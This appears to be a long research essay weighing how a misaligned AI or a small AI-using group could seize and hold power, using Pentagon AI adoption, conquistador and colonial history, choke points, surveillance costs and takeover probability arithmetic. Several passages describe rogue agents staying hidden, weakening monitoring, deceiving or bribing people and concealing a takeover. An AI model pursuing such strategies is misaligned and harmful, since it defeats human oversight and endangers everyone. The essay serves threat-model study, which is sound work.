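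Software has spread through the Pentagon much faster than autonomous weapons. In late 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models, 54 days after ordering it. About six months later it had 1.7 million active users, who had made 100,000 custom AI agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). That was about 42% of the defence workforce, and Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (2026) also reports less than half. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that counting users overstates adoption when people use a tool for only a small part of their work.

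Steckler's argument still has a problem, because Cotra's route starts with software. His study is mainly about autonomous drones, which he calls one of the hardest cases, and he accepts that software is simpler to build and spread. An AI that drafted orders, managed supplies and advised commanders could gain a great deal of influence before the army had many autonomous weapons.

### What war speeds up

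Ukraine shows how much faster an army can buy weapons when it fears defeat. Before 2022, Ukraine usually took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it cut this to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of fielding drones that fail, he replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2023 range from about 300,000 to 800,000. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the total for 2024 at 2.2 million, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones alone in 2025. By 2025, Ukraine was using roughly 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year.

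But Ukraine did not hand control of these drones to AI. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and every unmanned system still needs at least one. It uses AI for narrower jobs. A module costing about $300 can guide a drone to a target the pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link fails. Researchers found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The war removed most of the delay in buying drones, but people still control how they are used.

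Radio jamming could change that. A drone that can navigate and choose targets without a pilot's signals is much harder to jam, so both sides have a reason to remove the pilot. They also avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. Steckler judges that small, cheap drones still lack the computing power and batteries for full autonomy, but that large, expensive ones may soon be capable of it.

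In a total war with a country such as China, he expects political resistance and much of the bureaucracy to fall away first. Military culture would change next, once commanders saw how much they lost by fighting the old way. Industry would be harder to change, since the United States relies on China for batteries, rare earths and many simpler chips. The war with Iran is a smaller example of fast change. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to make an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

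The Pentagon is also trying to speed up without a total war. Steckler reports that it has abolished the separate offices that divided up programmes such as the Switchblade, and has put each group of related weapons under a single executive. This could fix one of Replicator's failings, though the new executives have also taken on work that several teams used to share. The Army has started SkyFoundry, a partnership with industry that aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years, but the Pentagon has missed such deadlines before. These changes are evidence that the Pentagon intends to buy drones on a much larger scale, but not of how much freedom commanders will give AI to control them.

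### When use becomes dependence

The war with Iran is the best available test of whether the American armed forces already depend on AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting platform. According to an official's figures in the Carnegie study, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven's image-recognition software, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added.

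Losing Claude would therefore have cut their capacity by 80%. The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The older software could still have handled that average, though perhaps not the busiest days. Without any AI, the staff would have fallen well short. It is also unclear how much the extra speed helped. Steckler argues that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

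Speed alone does not force an army to stop requiring human approval. Checking 5,000 targets a day, at one hour of an officer's time each, would take 625 officers on eight-hour shifts, a small number for a force of 2 million. The pressure to remove humans is much greater when a decision must be made in seconds, as in shooting down a missile. Rivalry would push humans out of such decisions first, and an army could automate them while still requiring approval for planned attacks. The danger is that officers would start approving whatever the AI recommended, and the approval rule would no longer give humans control.

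Individual commanders can also delay the adoption of AI. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Poor connections are another obstacle. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American armed forces to assume that most future operations will have little or no connectivity. Commanders who expect to lose contact with a data centre have a reason to keep practising without it. An AI running in that data centre would also struggle to command drones it could not reach, unless they carried a copy of it.

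The American government broke with Anthropic at about the time the war with Iran began, and OpenAI and Google both signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded. If their models can do the same work as Anthropic's, the Pentagon can drop one supplier without giving up AI. This would protect it if one company's AI agents went rogue, but would offer less protection in Cotra's worst case, where several companies train their models in similar ways and all the models turn out to be misaligned.

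Armed forces will probably come to depend more on AI. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that they will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive hacking. These jobs attract less attention than autonomous weapons, but an army cannot fight for long without supplies.

### Could an army take control back?

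To take control back, people must notice that something is wrong, be willing to act, and have another way to fight. Old equipment gives them another way to fight only if they still know how to use it. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* therefore recommends that armed forces slow the retirement of stand-alone technology and train people in skills that automation is displacing. Keeping the floppy-disk system would have followed the first recommendation.

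The Carnegie study contains evidence that the American armed forces might be bad at noticing and admitting a problem. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme until 2025 because it rewarded persistence and gave junior officers few ways to report that the idea had failed. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, concludes that the military resists changes but clings to them once it has made them. Resistance to change would delay Cotra's route, while clinging to changes already made would make it harder to reverse. If officers were slow to admit that a clumsy drone did not work, they might be slower still to doubt an AI that usually performed well.

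The Pentagon has also weakened its main weapons-testing office, which might catch such problems. In May 2025 it cut the office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80%. Testing may not expose an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to act, but less testing means fewer chances to find any fault.

None of this shows that an army has already lost the ability to take back control. American forces still have guarded, crewed and offline weapons, and people who can use them. The best way to measure the danger would be large exercises in which units lose their AI without warning and must keep fighting. Their performance after an hour, a week and a month would show how much they depend on it. If units did worse each year, commanders would know that their forces were approaching the situation Cotra fears.

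### Delay gives both sides time

Slow adoption gives people longer to discover rogue agents before an army depends on them. Suppose that a hidden group of agents has the same chance *q* of discovery each year, and must stay hidden for Y years until the armed forces cannot do without its systems. Its chance of staying hidden is:

(1 − *q*)^Y

With a 30% chance of discovery each year, the group has a 49% chance of staying undiscovered for two years but only a 3% chance for ten, so a slow Pentagon would be a strong defence. If the yearly chance is 5%, the group has about a 60% chance of staying undiscovered for all ten years, and the delay helps much less. Discovery could also become less likely over time if the agents weakened the company's monitoring, as Cotra expects them to try to do. The agents could also shorten the delay by doing work the Pentagon had asked for, such as helping to write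 software, train units and prepare contracts.

The same slowness would hamper a government trying to protect itself. The people defending military networks might need a committee to approve each new tool, while rogue agents would not. The Pentagon turned down an offer of Ukrainian help against Iranian drones, then asked for that help once the United States was at war with Iran. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and years of delay led to hundreds of deaths. Slow procurement does little harm to offline weapons, because they do not need new software to resist hackers. But networks for supplies, communications and intelligence need constant repairs, and if AI finds their flaws faster, officials will have less time to approve each repair.

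Steckler's evidence is mostly American and may not apply to other countries. The United States has enough old equipment and enough distance from its rivals to take its time. A smaller country facing invasion might hand over control much sooner, as might a ruler who trusted machines more than generals. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about full autonomy but also sees competitive pressure to adopt it. If one country gave AI control of its forces and began winning, American officials would have to choose between copying it quickly and relying on the slower forces they already had.

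## Holding what has been seized

Pizarro's men took Cuzco, the Inca capital, a year after they captured Atahualpa. The Spaniards needed almost 39 more years to destroy the last Inca state. An army with AI might win its battles much faster than they did, but it would not necessarily control the country any sooner.

### Peru after the capture of Cuzco

In December 1533 the Spaniards crowned Atahualpa's half-brother Manco Inca, who was about 20 and had joined them against the remains of Atahualpa's army. They humiliated him, and when he tried to escape in 1535 they locked him up. The next April they let him leave Cuzco for a religious ceremony after he promised to bring back a golden statue, but he returned with an army.

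*The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) puts the Inca army at perhaps 100,000 men, against 196 Spaniards and about 2,000 local allies. The siege began on 6 May 1536. The Incas set fire to the thatched roofs with heated stones and took most of the city. The Spaniards held on because their horsemen could break up Inca formations, they recaptured the fortress above the city, and local people brought them food at night.

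Francisco Pizarro sent two relief forces from Lima, one with 60 horses and the other with 80. An Inca general trapped both in ravines and destroyed them. Only about 20 Spaniards died defending Cuzco, but Cartwright counts more than 700 killed in the surrounding country and in the relief forces. That is over four times as many men as Pizarro brought into Inca territory in 1532.

Manco could not keep his army together because most of his soldiers were farmers, who had to leave in August for the harvest or their communities would have starved. He gathered forces for a second siege, but Spanish reinforcements were arriving from other colonies, and Pizarro's partner Almagro was returning from Chile with 400 men. Manco withdrew in March 1537.

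He hoped the Spaniards would fight each other, and they did. Almagro seized Cuzco, lost a battle to the Pizarros the next year, and was executed. His supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541. In 1542 Spain issued the New Laws, which limited what settlers could demand from local people. Francisco's brother Gonzalo led a revolt against the laws, and the rebels killed the king's viceroy. According to Anthony (2016), they paralysed the colonial government and ruled in the king's name without his permission until a royal envoy defeated them in 1548.

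Manco, meanwhile, set up a small state in Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains beyond Cuzco. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* describes two early Spanish expeditions that reached its main town, Vitcos, after he had fled. His men raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards had to build a new town along it. Around 1544, Spanish refugees he had sheltered murdered him in the hope of earning a pardon.

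The Spaniards then tried to buy peace. In 1557 Manco's son Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba in return for a rich estate, but he died about three years later. The agreement had not covered his brother Titu Cusi, who still ruled there, so the Spaniards had to negotiate again, and they reached a treaty in 1566. After Titu Cusi's death, Incas killed an envoy from the new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, and Toledo sent an army. Several hundred Spaniards and their Andean allies entered the town of Vilcabamba on 24 June 1572 and found it burned and empty. They hunted down the last ruler, Tupac Amaru, and Toledo had him beheaded in Cuzco that September.

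Historians date the end of the conquest differently because they mean different things by control. Rowe (1957), in *The Incas Under Spanish Colonial Institutions*, considers the Spanish hold on the country secure from 1539, when a large Inca army surrendered, but treats Toledo's measures in the 1570s as the true end of the conquest. Cartwright dates the end to the 1550s, after the Spaniards had stopped most of their own civil wars. *The Economic Transformation of the Inca Heartland* reports that writers in the early seventeenth century already thought Toledo's programme had failed.

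### Ruling through local lords

Spain governed Peru and Mexico with very few officials of its own. It relied on indirect rule, governing through people who already had local authority. The main institution was the encomienda, a grant that entitled a Spaniard, the encomendero, to labour and tribute from a district. He collected both through the district's hereditary lords, the caciques.

Garfias and Sellars explain in *From Conquest to Centralization* what the Crown gained and lost from this arrangement in Mexico. Encomenderos knew their districts, put down revolts and collected taxes, so the Crown needed only a small administration. But they kept much of the revenue and had their own armed men. Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt in Peru showed how dangerous such men could be to the Crown.

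Peru's government tried to regain control in 1565, after it discovered plans for an Inca rising. It put royal officials called corregidores in charge of the caciques, but these new middlemen also escaped the Crown's control. They served short terms for low pay, and Rowe finds that most came to make a fortune. They forced people to buy goods at inflated prices, and their victims had little chance of redress because the corregidor was also the local judge. In about 1741 one man paid 16,000 pesos for a five-year post with a normal salary of 800 pesos a year.

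Toledo intervened more directly in people's lives. He moved at least 1.5 million people into Spanish-style towns, where priests and officials could supervise them. Inca leaders offered him 800,000 pesos to stop, and he refused. He also expanded the mita, an Inca system of rotating compulsory labour, to supply the silver mines at Potosí. One adult man in seven from the affected provinces had to go there for a year, which came to 14,248 men in 1578. The caciques had to find these men, and later pay if they sent too few.

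A simple condition describes when a ruler gains by removing the middlemen. Suppose a province yields T a year and local elites keep a share *k* of it. Direct rule would cost an extra G in salaries and raise the yearly chance of a revolt by *p*, and a revolt would cost R. The ruler gains from direct rule if:

*k*T > G + *p*R

If the province yields 100 and the elites keep 40, replacing them saves the ruler 40. If new officials cost 15 and add a 10% chance of a revolt costing 300, direct rule costs 45 on average, so the ruler keeps the elites. If the added chance falls to 5%, direct rule costs 30 and the ruler replaces them.

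Mexico's history fits this reasoning. Its Indigenous population fell by up to 90% in the first century of Spanish rule, mainly because of disease. Garfias and Sellars found that the Crown took over from encomenderos faster where the population fell faster. To check that the deaths were driving the change, they used tree rings to identify droughts followed by wet years, a pattern that tended to bring epidemics. They argue that where more people died, survivors were less able to rebel and encomenderos had less income to defend. In Yucatán, where more people survived, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century.

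Rulers can make this change even when the population has not collapsed. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* finds that armed groups in eastern Congo first govern through village chiefs, then gradually take over taxation and justice. The chiefs help them do this by persuading villagers to accept the group.

A misaligned AI, or a small group using AI, would probably also begin by giving instructions to existing ministries, companies and police forces. It might learn what their officials know much faster than an armed group or a colonial governor could, and so need those officials for less time. While it still needed them, they could disobey or organize against it. In Peru, indirect rule left a class of Inca leaders in place for more than two centuries. In 1780 Thupa Amaro, whose uncle had been a cacique, helped lead a rebellion that at one point held the country from Cuzco to Tarija, except for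 a few besieged cities.

### Iraq after 2003

An American-led force of about 175,000 troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. On 1 May President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations. About 140 American troops had died by then, a number that rose to nearly 4,500 by the time the last American forces left in December 2011.

Some people had expected the occupation to need far more soldiers than the invasion. General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told Congress in February 2003 that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. James Quinlivan of the research organization RAND had noted in 1995 that Britain used around 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants in its difficult campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. For Iraq's 25 million people, that ratio gives 500,000 soldiers and police.

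The occupation authority also dismissed most of the people it could have ruled through. In May 2003 it barred senior members of the former ruling Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi armed forces, which had about 385,000 members. Many of these men had weapons and military training, and now had no income. An insurgency grew, followed by a civil war between Sunni and Shia groups.

American troop numbers peaked at about 170,000 in late 2007. By then the United States was also paying Sunni fighters, many of them former insurgents, to police their own areas. About 100,000 joined, and violence fell sharply. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro argue in *Testing the Surge* (2012) that neither the extra troops nor the local fighters alone would have been enough. The Americans had turned to a form of indirect rule four years after dismantling the institutions that could have provided it. The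 improvement did not last, and in June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

AI could have helped the occupiers identify insurgents, translate conversations and find bombs. It would have helped much less with the shortage of people to patrol the streets, unless it came with robots that could do the job. Better analysis might not have prevented the decision to dissolve the army, since several American officials already thought it was a mistake.

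### Afonso's ports

Afonso, the Portuguese commander, avoided most of the burdens of occupation because he wanted only a few choke points, places that most of the region's shipping had to pass. He attacked four important ports.

| Port | Why it mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | Entrance to the Persian Gulf | Submitted in 1507; Afonso left in 1508 after some of his captains deserted, and regained control in 1515 |
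| Goa | Harbour on India's west coast | Captured early in 1510, lost in May, retaken in November |
| Malacca | Strait between the Indian Ocean and China | Captured in August 1511 with about 1,200 men |
| Aden | Approach to the Red Sea | Attack failed in March 1513 |

At Aden, the ladders broke under the weight of the soldiers climbing the walls, and Afonso withdrew the same day. He never took the city, so merchants who wanted to avoid the Portuguese could still use the Red Sea. He also did not yet hold Hormuz securely in 1513, so Kokotajlo is wrong that he had completed his plan by then.

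Portugal required merchant ships in the Indian Ocean to buy passes and could seize ships that sailed without them, but it had too few vessels to watch the whole ocean. Muslim merchants left Portuguese-held Malacca for other ports, especially Aceh in Sumatra, which later sent pepper directly to the Red Sea. The historian Frederic Lane argued in 1940 that by the 1560s Venice was buying about as much pepper through Egypt as it had before the Portuguese reached India. Portuguese officials also traded for themselves and took bribes, which weakened the monopoly further. Portugal had planned to control the region's trade but ended up taxing only part of it.

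Whoever holds a choke point can charge no more than the extra cost of going round it. If shipping a cargo through Malacca costs 10 and avoiding it costs 14, the port's owner can charge up to 4 before merchants leave. As merchants build up other ports, the cost of avoiding Malacca falls, and so does the highest toll the owner can charge.

Portugal still held the ports for a long time considering how small its force was. It kept Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641 and Goa until 1961. A coastal fort needed a garrison and ships to supply it, but it didn't need everyone inland to obey. Afonso's success is therefore good evidence that a small group can hold valuable positions for a long time, but only weak evidence that it can control everything that depends on them.

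### Choke points in an economy that depends on AI

The closest modern equivalents are goods and services that many organizations need and cannot quickly replace. Seizing some of them would take effect slowly. If someone seized the factories of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, for example, existing chips would keep working. This would give other countries time to respond, though perhaps not enough to build a replacement.

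Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors, are a faster-acting example. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. The American and Chinese governments soon exchanged trade concessions. In July the Pentagon bought a stake in an American rare-earth producer to reduce its dependence on China. China had gained bargaining power, but using it gave its customers a reason to find other suppliers, just as traders had reason to find routes around Malacca.

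Software can act within minutes. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most of the machines were working again within about a week. Someone who controlled such an update channel could try to spy on the computers or take them over. A cloud provider or AI company could have similar power if banks, hospitals and ministries could not operate without its systems.

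Afonso's forts had cannon and a fleet, but police can usually enter a company's offices and data centres. Unless the holder of a modern choke point has armed protection or government support, its main threat is to switch off or destroy the service. That threat can delay an attack, but the holder loses the choke point if it has to carry it out. Government control would remove much of this weakness, which is another reason a head of government using AI may be more dangerous than a company acting alone.

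### Would automation make rule cheaper?

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Even so, it could listen closely to only a small share of the population. Suppose each person speaks 16,000 words a day, phones record all of it, and an AI can read a million words for 10 cents. Reading everything 16 million people said would cost about $26,000 a day, or a little over $9 million a year.

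In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could use surveillance on this scale to find and suppress dissent before it spreads. Like Forethought, he warns that autonomous machines would carry out orders that people might refuse. *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how China already uses AI in policing, courts and prisons.

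There is some evidence that automated surveillance helps governments reduce protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. The study covers an established government with a large police force, so it is better evidence about keeping power than about imposing a new government on a hostile country.

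Surveillance also creates work for police. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, police in a country of 16 million people would get 16,000 false leads daily. Better AI could check most of these without sending anyone out, but it would still need officers or robots to make arrests. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Police used phone data to trace some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance made it easier to punish individuals, but the government still had to deal with a grievance that millions shared.

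In the condition for direct rule, automation would lower both G, the cost of officials, and *p*, the added chance of a revolt. A ruler with good enough AI could therefore remove middlemen much sooner than Spain did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces them in those roles, a government loses a reason to keep people content, whether or not anyone has staged a coup.

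The usual objection is that rulers will need people until robots replace them. Under Quinlivan's ratio, policing the 340 million people in the United States would take 6.8 million robots, and policing the world would take about 164 million. At 10 million a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's forecast for 2030, building the worldwide force would take more than 16 years, though production could become much faster in that time. Fewer robots might also be enough if they worked all day and shared information perfectly. A ruler who already had a loyal police force would need fewer still.

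### Would an AI need to rule anyone?

A small group that seizes a country usually wants something from its population, such as taxes, labour or recognition. The Spaniards in Peru wanted silver and needed people to mine it. An AI indifferent to people might want only power stations, factories and data centres. It would have no reason to collect tribute or convert anyone to its views, so much of what made Peru slow to govern would not apply.

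An AI would still have to stop people from damaging what it needed. Iraqi insurgents repeatedly blew up pipelines and power lines, and for years after the invasion Baghdad often had far fewer hours of electricity than before. In April 2013 unknown attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and repairs took almost a month. An AI could put power plants beside its data centres and guard both, much as Afonso held forts without holding the country behind them. But the plants would need fuel and spare parts from suppliers outside the guarded site, and those suppliers would need fuel and parts from others.

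During that period the AI would also need workers. Several hundred thousand people generate and deliver electricity in the United States alone. They need food, fuel, medicine and transport, so the AI could not protect only them while the rest of the economy failed. It would have to persuade or force a large part of society to keep working, which is the task it was supposed to avoid. Hiding the takeover might be the easiest way to do this, because people who think nothing has changed will keep going to work.

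How long this lasts depends on how fast robots can take over the jobs that keep the machines running. If that takes ten years, the AI has to govern for that long, directly or through people who obey it, but if it takes one year, the AI could perhaps manage with threats, bribes and deception. An AI that could already run its own supply chain when it seized power would not need people's cooperation. People would then lack the bargaining power that workers in Peru always had because the Spaniards could not get silver without them, and the AI might treat people only as a possible source of sabotage.

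## Failed attempts and the odds of success

Most of the campaigns described so far succeeded, at least for a time, so we cannot use them to estimate how often small forces win. More people have heard of Cortés, because he brought down an empire, than of the commanders who starved while searching for one. Suppose that 100 expeditions set out and ten succeed, and that popular histories cover nine of the successes and nine of the failures. A reader of those histories would think that half of all expeditions succeed, rather than a tenth.

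In his essay, Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases, and did not think the conquistadors had many failures for each success. But he had found Afonso by looking for a third case, and a search for successful conquerors leaves out those who failed. When a listener asked after the talk whether any had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He did not know about the rest of the world.

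### Five defeats

The attempts below all failed, although Spain and the East India Company kept some of what they already held.

| Attempt | Attacking force | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Narváez in Florida, 1527–36 | About 300 men marched inland | All but four |
| De Soto in North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 men | About half, including De Soto |
| Spain in southern Chile, 1541–1641 | About 150 men at first, some 2,000 paid soldiers by the early 1600s | Two governors and seven towns, among much else |
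| Portugal in Morocco, 1578 | About 17,000 men | About 8,000 dead, nearly all the rest captured |
| East India Company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | About 600 soldiers sent to Bengal at the start | About 200 dead at one base, mostly from fever |

Pánfilo de Narváez had helped conquer Cuba and, in 1520, led the force sent to Mexico to arrest Cortés. In April 1528 he landed near Tampa Bay and sent his ships along the coast to find a harbour. According to Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, the expedition's treasurer, each man marched inland with two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon, about a day's food. The ships never found them again. The Apalachee people kept attacking the men, who seized their maize and then retreated to the coast. There the men ate their horses, made nails from their stirrups and spurs, and built five boats, all of which were wrecked or lost along the Gulf coast. Cabeza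 de Vaca and three others survived, partly by working as traders and healers among local peoples, and reached Spanish Mexico on foot in 1536. The expedition failed mainly because it lacked supplies, and it had no ally to feed it.

Hernando de Soto was better prepared. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and had come home rich. He brought more than 200 horses and a herd of pigs, which walked with the army and bred along the way. He also copied Pizarro's method by seizing chiefs and making them provide food and porters. But the region was divided into many chiefdoms, and a captured chief had no authority outside his own, so De Soto had to start again in each one. In October 1540 a chief named Tascalusa led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila, where the Spaniards killed a great many people but lost most of their baggage in a fire. At least one chief, Casqui, used De Soto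 against a neighbour, much as the Tlaxcalans had used Cortés, but there was no empire for them to overthrow. De Soto died in 1542, and the survivors escaped down the Mississippi the next year.

Kokotajlo suggested that the conquistadors won partly through cunning they had learned from experience. De Soto had as much relevant experience as almost anyone alive but still failed, so if Kokotajlo is right, experience was not enough without a suitable target.

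The Mapuche of southern Chile also had no single ruler to capture. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into their land. A young Mapuche named Lautaro had worked in Valdivia's stables as a captive and learned how the Spaniards fought. In December 1553 Lautaro's forces killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him. The Mapuche soon had cavalry of their own. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler, Tupac Amaru, 26 years earlier. Within about six years the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain had local allies and silver from Peru to pay for the war, but the war went on long enough for the Mapuche to learn. In 1641 Spain accepted the river as a border. The Chilean army finished occupying the territory in 1883.

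King Sebastian of Portugal, who was 24, invaded Morocco with a deposed sultan who wanted his throne back. The deposed sultan brought few supporters, and hardly any more joined him after the landing. Sebastian could have sailed to his first objective, the port of Larache, but he marched inland in the summer heat with food running short. On 4 August 1578 he met an army perhaps three times the size of his own, which also had guns and cannon. Sebastian, the deposed sultan and the reigning sultan all died that day. Sebastian left no children, and two years later the king of Spain took the Portuguese throne.

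Delay did more damage in the East India Company's war. The directors in London decided to force better trading terms from the Mughal Empire and to seize the port of Chittagong. Their ships arrived at different times, and in October 1686 a street fight in Hooghly started the war before the force had fully assembled. The Company's men retreated to Hijli, a malarial island, where many of them died. On the other side of India, Mughal forces landed at Bombay and besieged the fort for more than a year. In 1690 the Company asked for pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. The emperor Aurangzeb could have expelled it for good, but he treated it as a troublesome business partner and let it resume trading because the trade was useful to him. That August the Company's agent returned to the village in Bengal that became Calcutta, from which the Company took over the province two generations later.

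### Did Europeans have a military advantage?

J. C. Sharman, who studies international relations, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that such defeats were not exceptions. In his view, Europeans had no general military superiority over the great powers of Asia and Africa between about 1500 and 1750. He points out that Europeans went overseas in small, often private expeditions, and that hardly any of the large, drilled, state-funded armies that historians often use to explain Europe's rise were sent. In Asia, these expeditions survived largely by deferring to local rulers and concentrating on sea trade, which the land empires cared less about. He thinks people exaggerate Europe's early strength because they know that it dominated the world by 1900.

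The historian Tonio Andrade had already argued for a narrower advantage in *Lost Colony* (2011). He studied the siege of a Dutch fort on Taiwan by Koxinga, a Chinese commander who landed in 1661 with about 25,000 men. Andrade found that Koxinga's cannon and drill were as good as those of the Dutch. But the fort's projecting corners let a garrison of little more than a thousand fire on attackers from several sides, and Dutch ships sailed better against the wind. One reached Java against the monsoon to ask for help. Koxinga needed nine months to take the fort, and his army nearly starved during the siege.

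Andrade's evidence fits the failed expeditions better than the claim that Europeans were generally superior or the claim that they had no advantage. European forts and ships worked well on coasts, where Afonso took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, though the attacks he joined at Calicut and Aden failed. Narváez, De Soto and Sebastian all got into trouble after marching away from their ships. An AI might have a similarly uneven advantage, with a large lead in software and little or none in moving equipment across a country.

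### How many failures for each success?

If Kokotajlo's guess of six to twelve failed parties is right, and Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, between 14% and 25% of expeditions succeeded. The true number of failures was probably higher. Pizarro turned back from two voyages down the Pacific coast in the 1520s before he conquered Peru on the third. Francisco de Montejo and his son needed three campaigns between 1527 and 1546 to take most of Yucatán, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

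There were also more than two successes. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada conquered the Muisca, a rich people in the highlands of Colombia, in 1537 and 1538, after losing roughly three quarters of his men on the way. If he had turned back a few weeks earlier, he would be remembered, if at all, as a failure like Narváez.

The success rate depends heavily on which expeditions we count. If we count every ambitious expedition that landed, most seem to have failed. If we count only those that reached a large empire with a capital and a ruler, the Spaniards did remarkably well, and Kokotajlo's claim largely holds for the Americas. The second count is fair evidence that a small force can beat a huge one. But the first is a better model for estimating the chance that a future AI will take over, because we do not know in advance whether the AI will find a society it can capture from the centre.

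Datasets of coups include the failures and show that about half of attempts succeed, but nobody seems to have compiled a similarly full list of expeditions. Someone in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk half-remembered reading that 19 of 21 attempts to conquer India had succeeded. Even if that figure comes from a real list, the list probably leaves out armies that never got past the frontier.

No one has ever conquered the whole world, so the base rate for global conquest is zero. One commenter asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has finished the process. Another replied that nobody has all the world's money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Communication and loyalty get harder to maintain as an empire grows. A third commenter roughly estimated that large premodern empires stopped growing at about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about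 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. A global takeover by an AI would be unprecedented, but the human record doesn't settle whether one could happen, because an AI that could copy itself and send messages instantly might escape some of these limits.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Without a usable base rate, people try to estimate the odds from the parts of a plan, as Steckler does in arguing that the obstacles to a takeover compound. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has a chance of:

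0.8^10 ≈ 11%

The usual reply is that an AI could have many plans. If it has five independent routes and each has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The arithmetic behind both answers is right, but they hold only if the steps are independent. Suppose we do not know how capable the AI will be. There is a 50% chance that it is strong and completes each step 97% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is weak and completes each step 63% of the time. The average chance of completing a single step is still 80%. But the strong AI completes all ten steps 74% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time, so the overall chance is about 37%, more than three times the first answer.

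The same kind of uncertainty lowers the chance that at least one of many routes works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is strong enough to have a 41% chance on each of five routes, and otherwise it has a 1% chance on each. The average for a route is still 5%, but the chance that at least one works is about 14% instead of 23%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. People who answer Steckler by pointing out that the steps are correlated should therefore also lower their own estimate of the chance that at least one route works.

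How the problem is divided up can also make the answer too low or too high. A sceptic can split one step into three and multiply by 80% each time. Someone more worried can add fifty far-fetched routes at 1% each, which gives almost 40%. To avoid the sceptic's mistake, each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. An AI that has secretly taken over a company's computers has shown that it is good at hiding, so its chance of staying hidden next month is better than it looked at the start. Checking what the routes have in common helps avoid the other mistake. If all fifty need the same data centre, guards could block them all by switching it off, so the routes should not be counted as independent.

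The step-by-step calculation also assumes that one failure ends the plan, but Cortés lost two thirds of his men in one night and still won. If the AI gets a second, independent try at any step it fails, each step's chance of success rises from 80% to 96%, and the whole plan's from 11% to 66%.

The reliability of each step matters as much as the number of steps. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents can do far more than they can do reliably, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but does not expect it to last. The protection could disappear quickly, because a ten-step plan has an 11% chance of success when each step has an 80% chance, but a 60% chance when each step has 95%, and a 90% chance when each has 99%.

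### When would an AI try?

These odds matter only if an AI makes an attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to make and follow long plans. It must also consider takeover among its options, care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful, and judge takeover better than the best harmless alternative.

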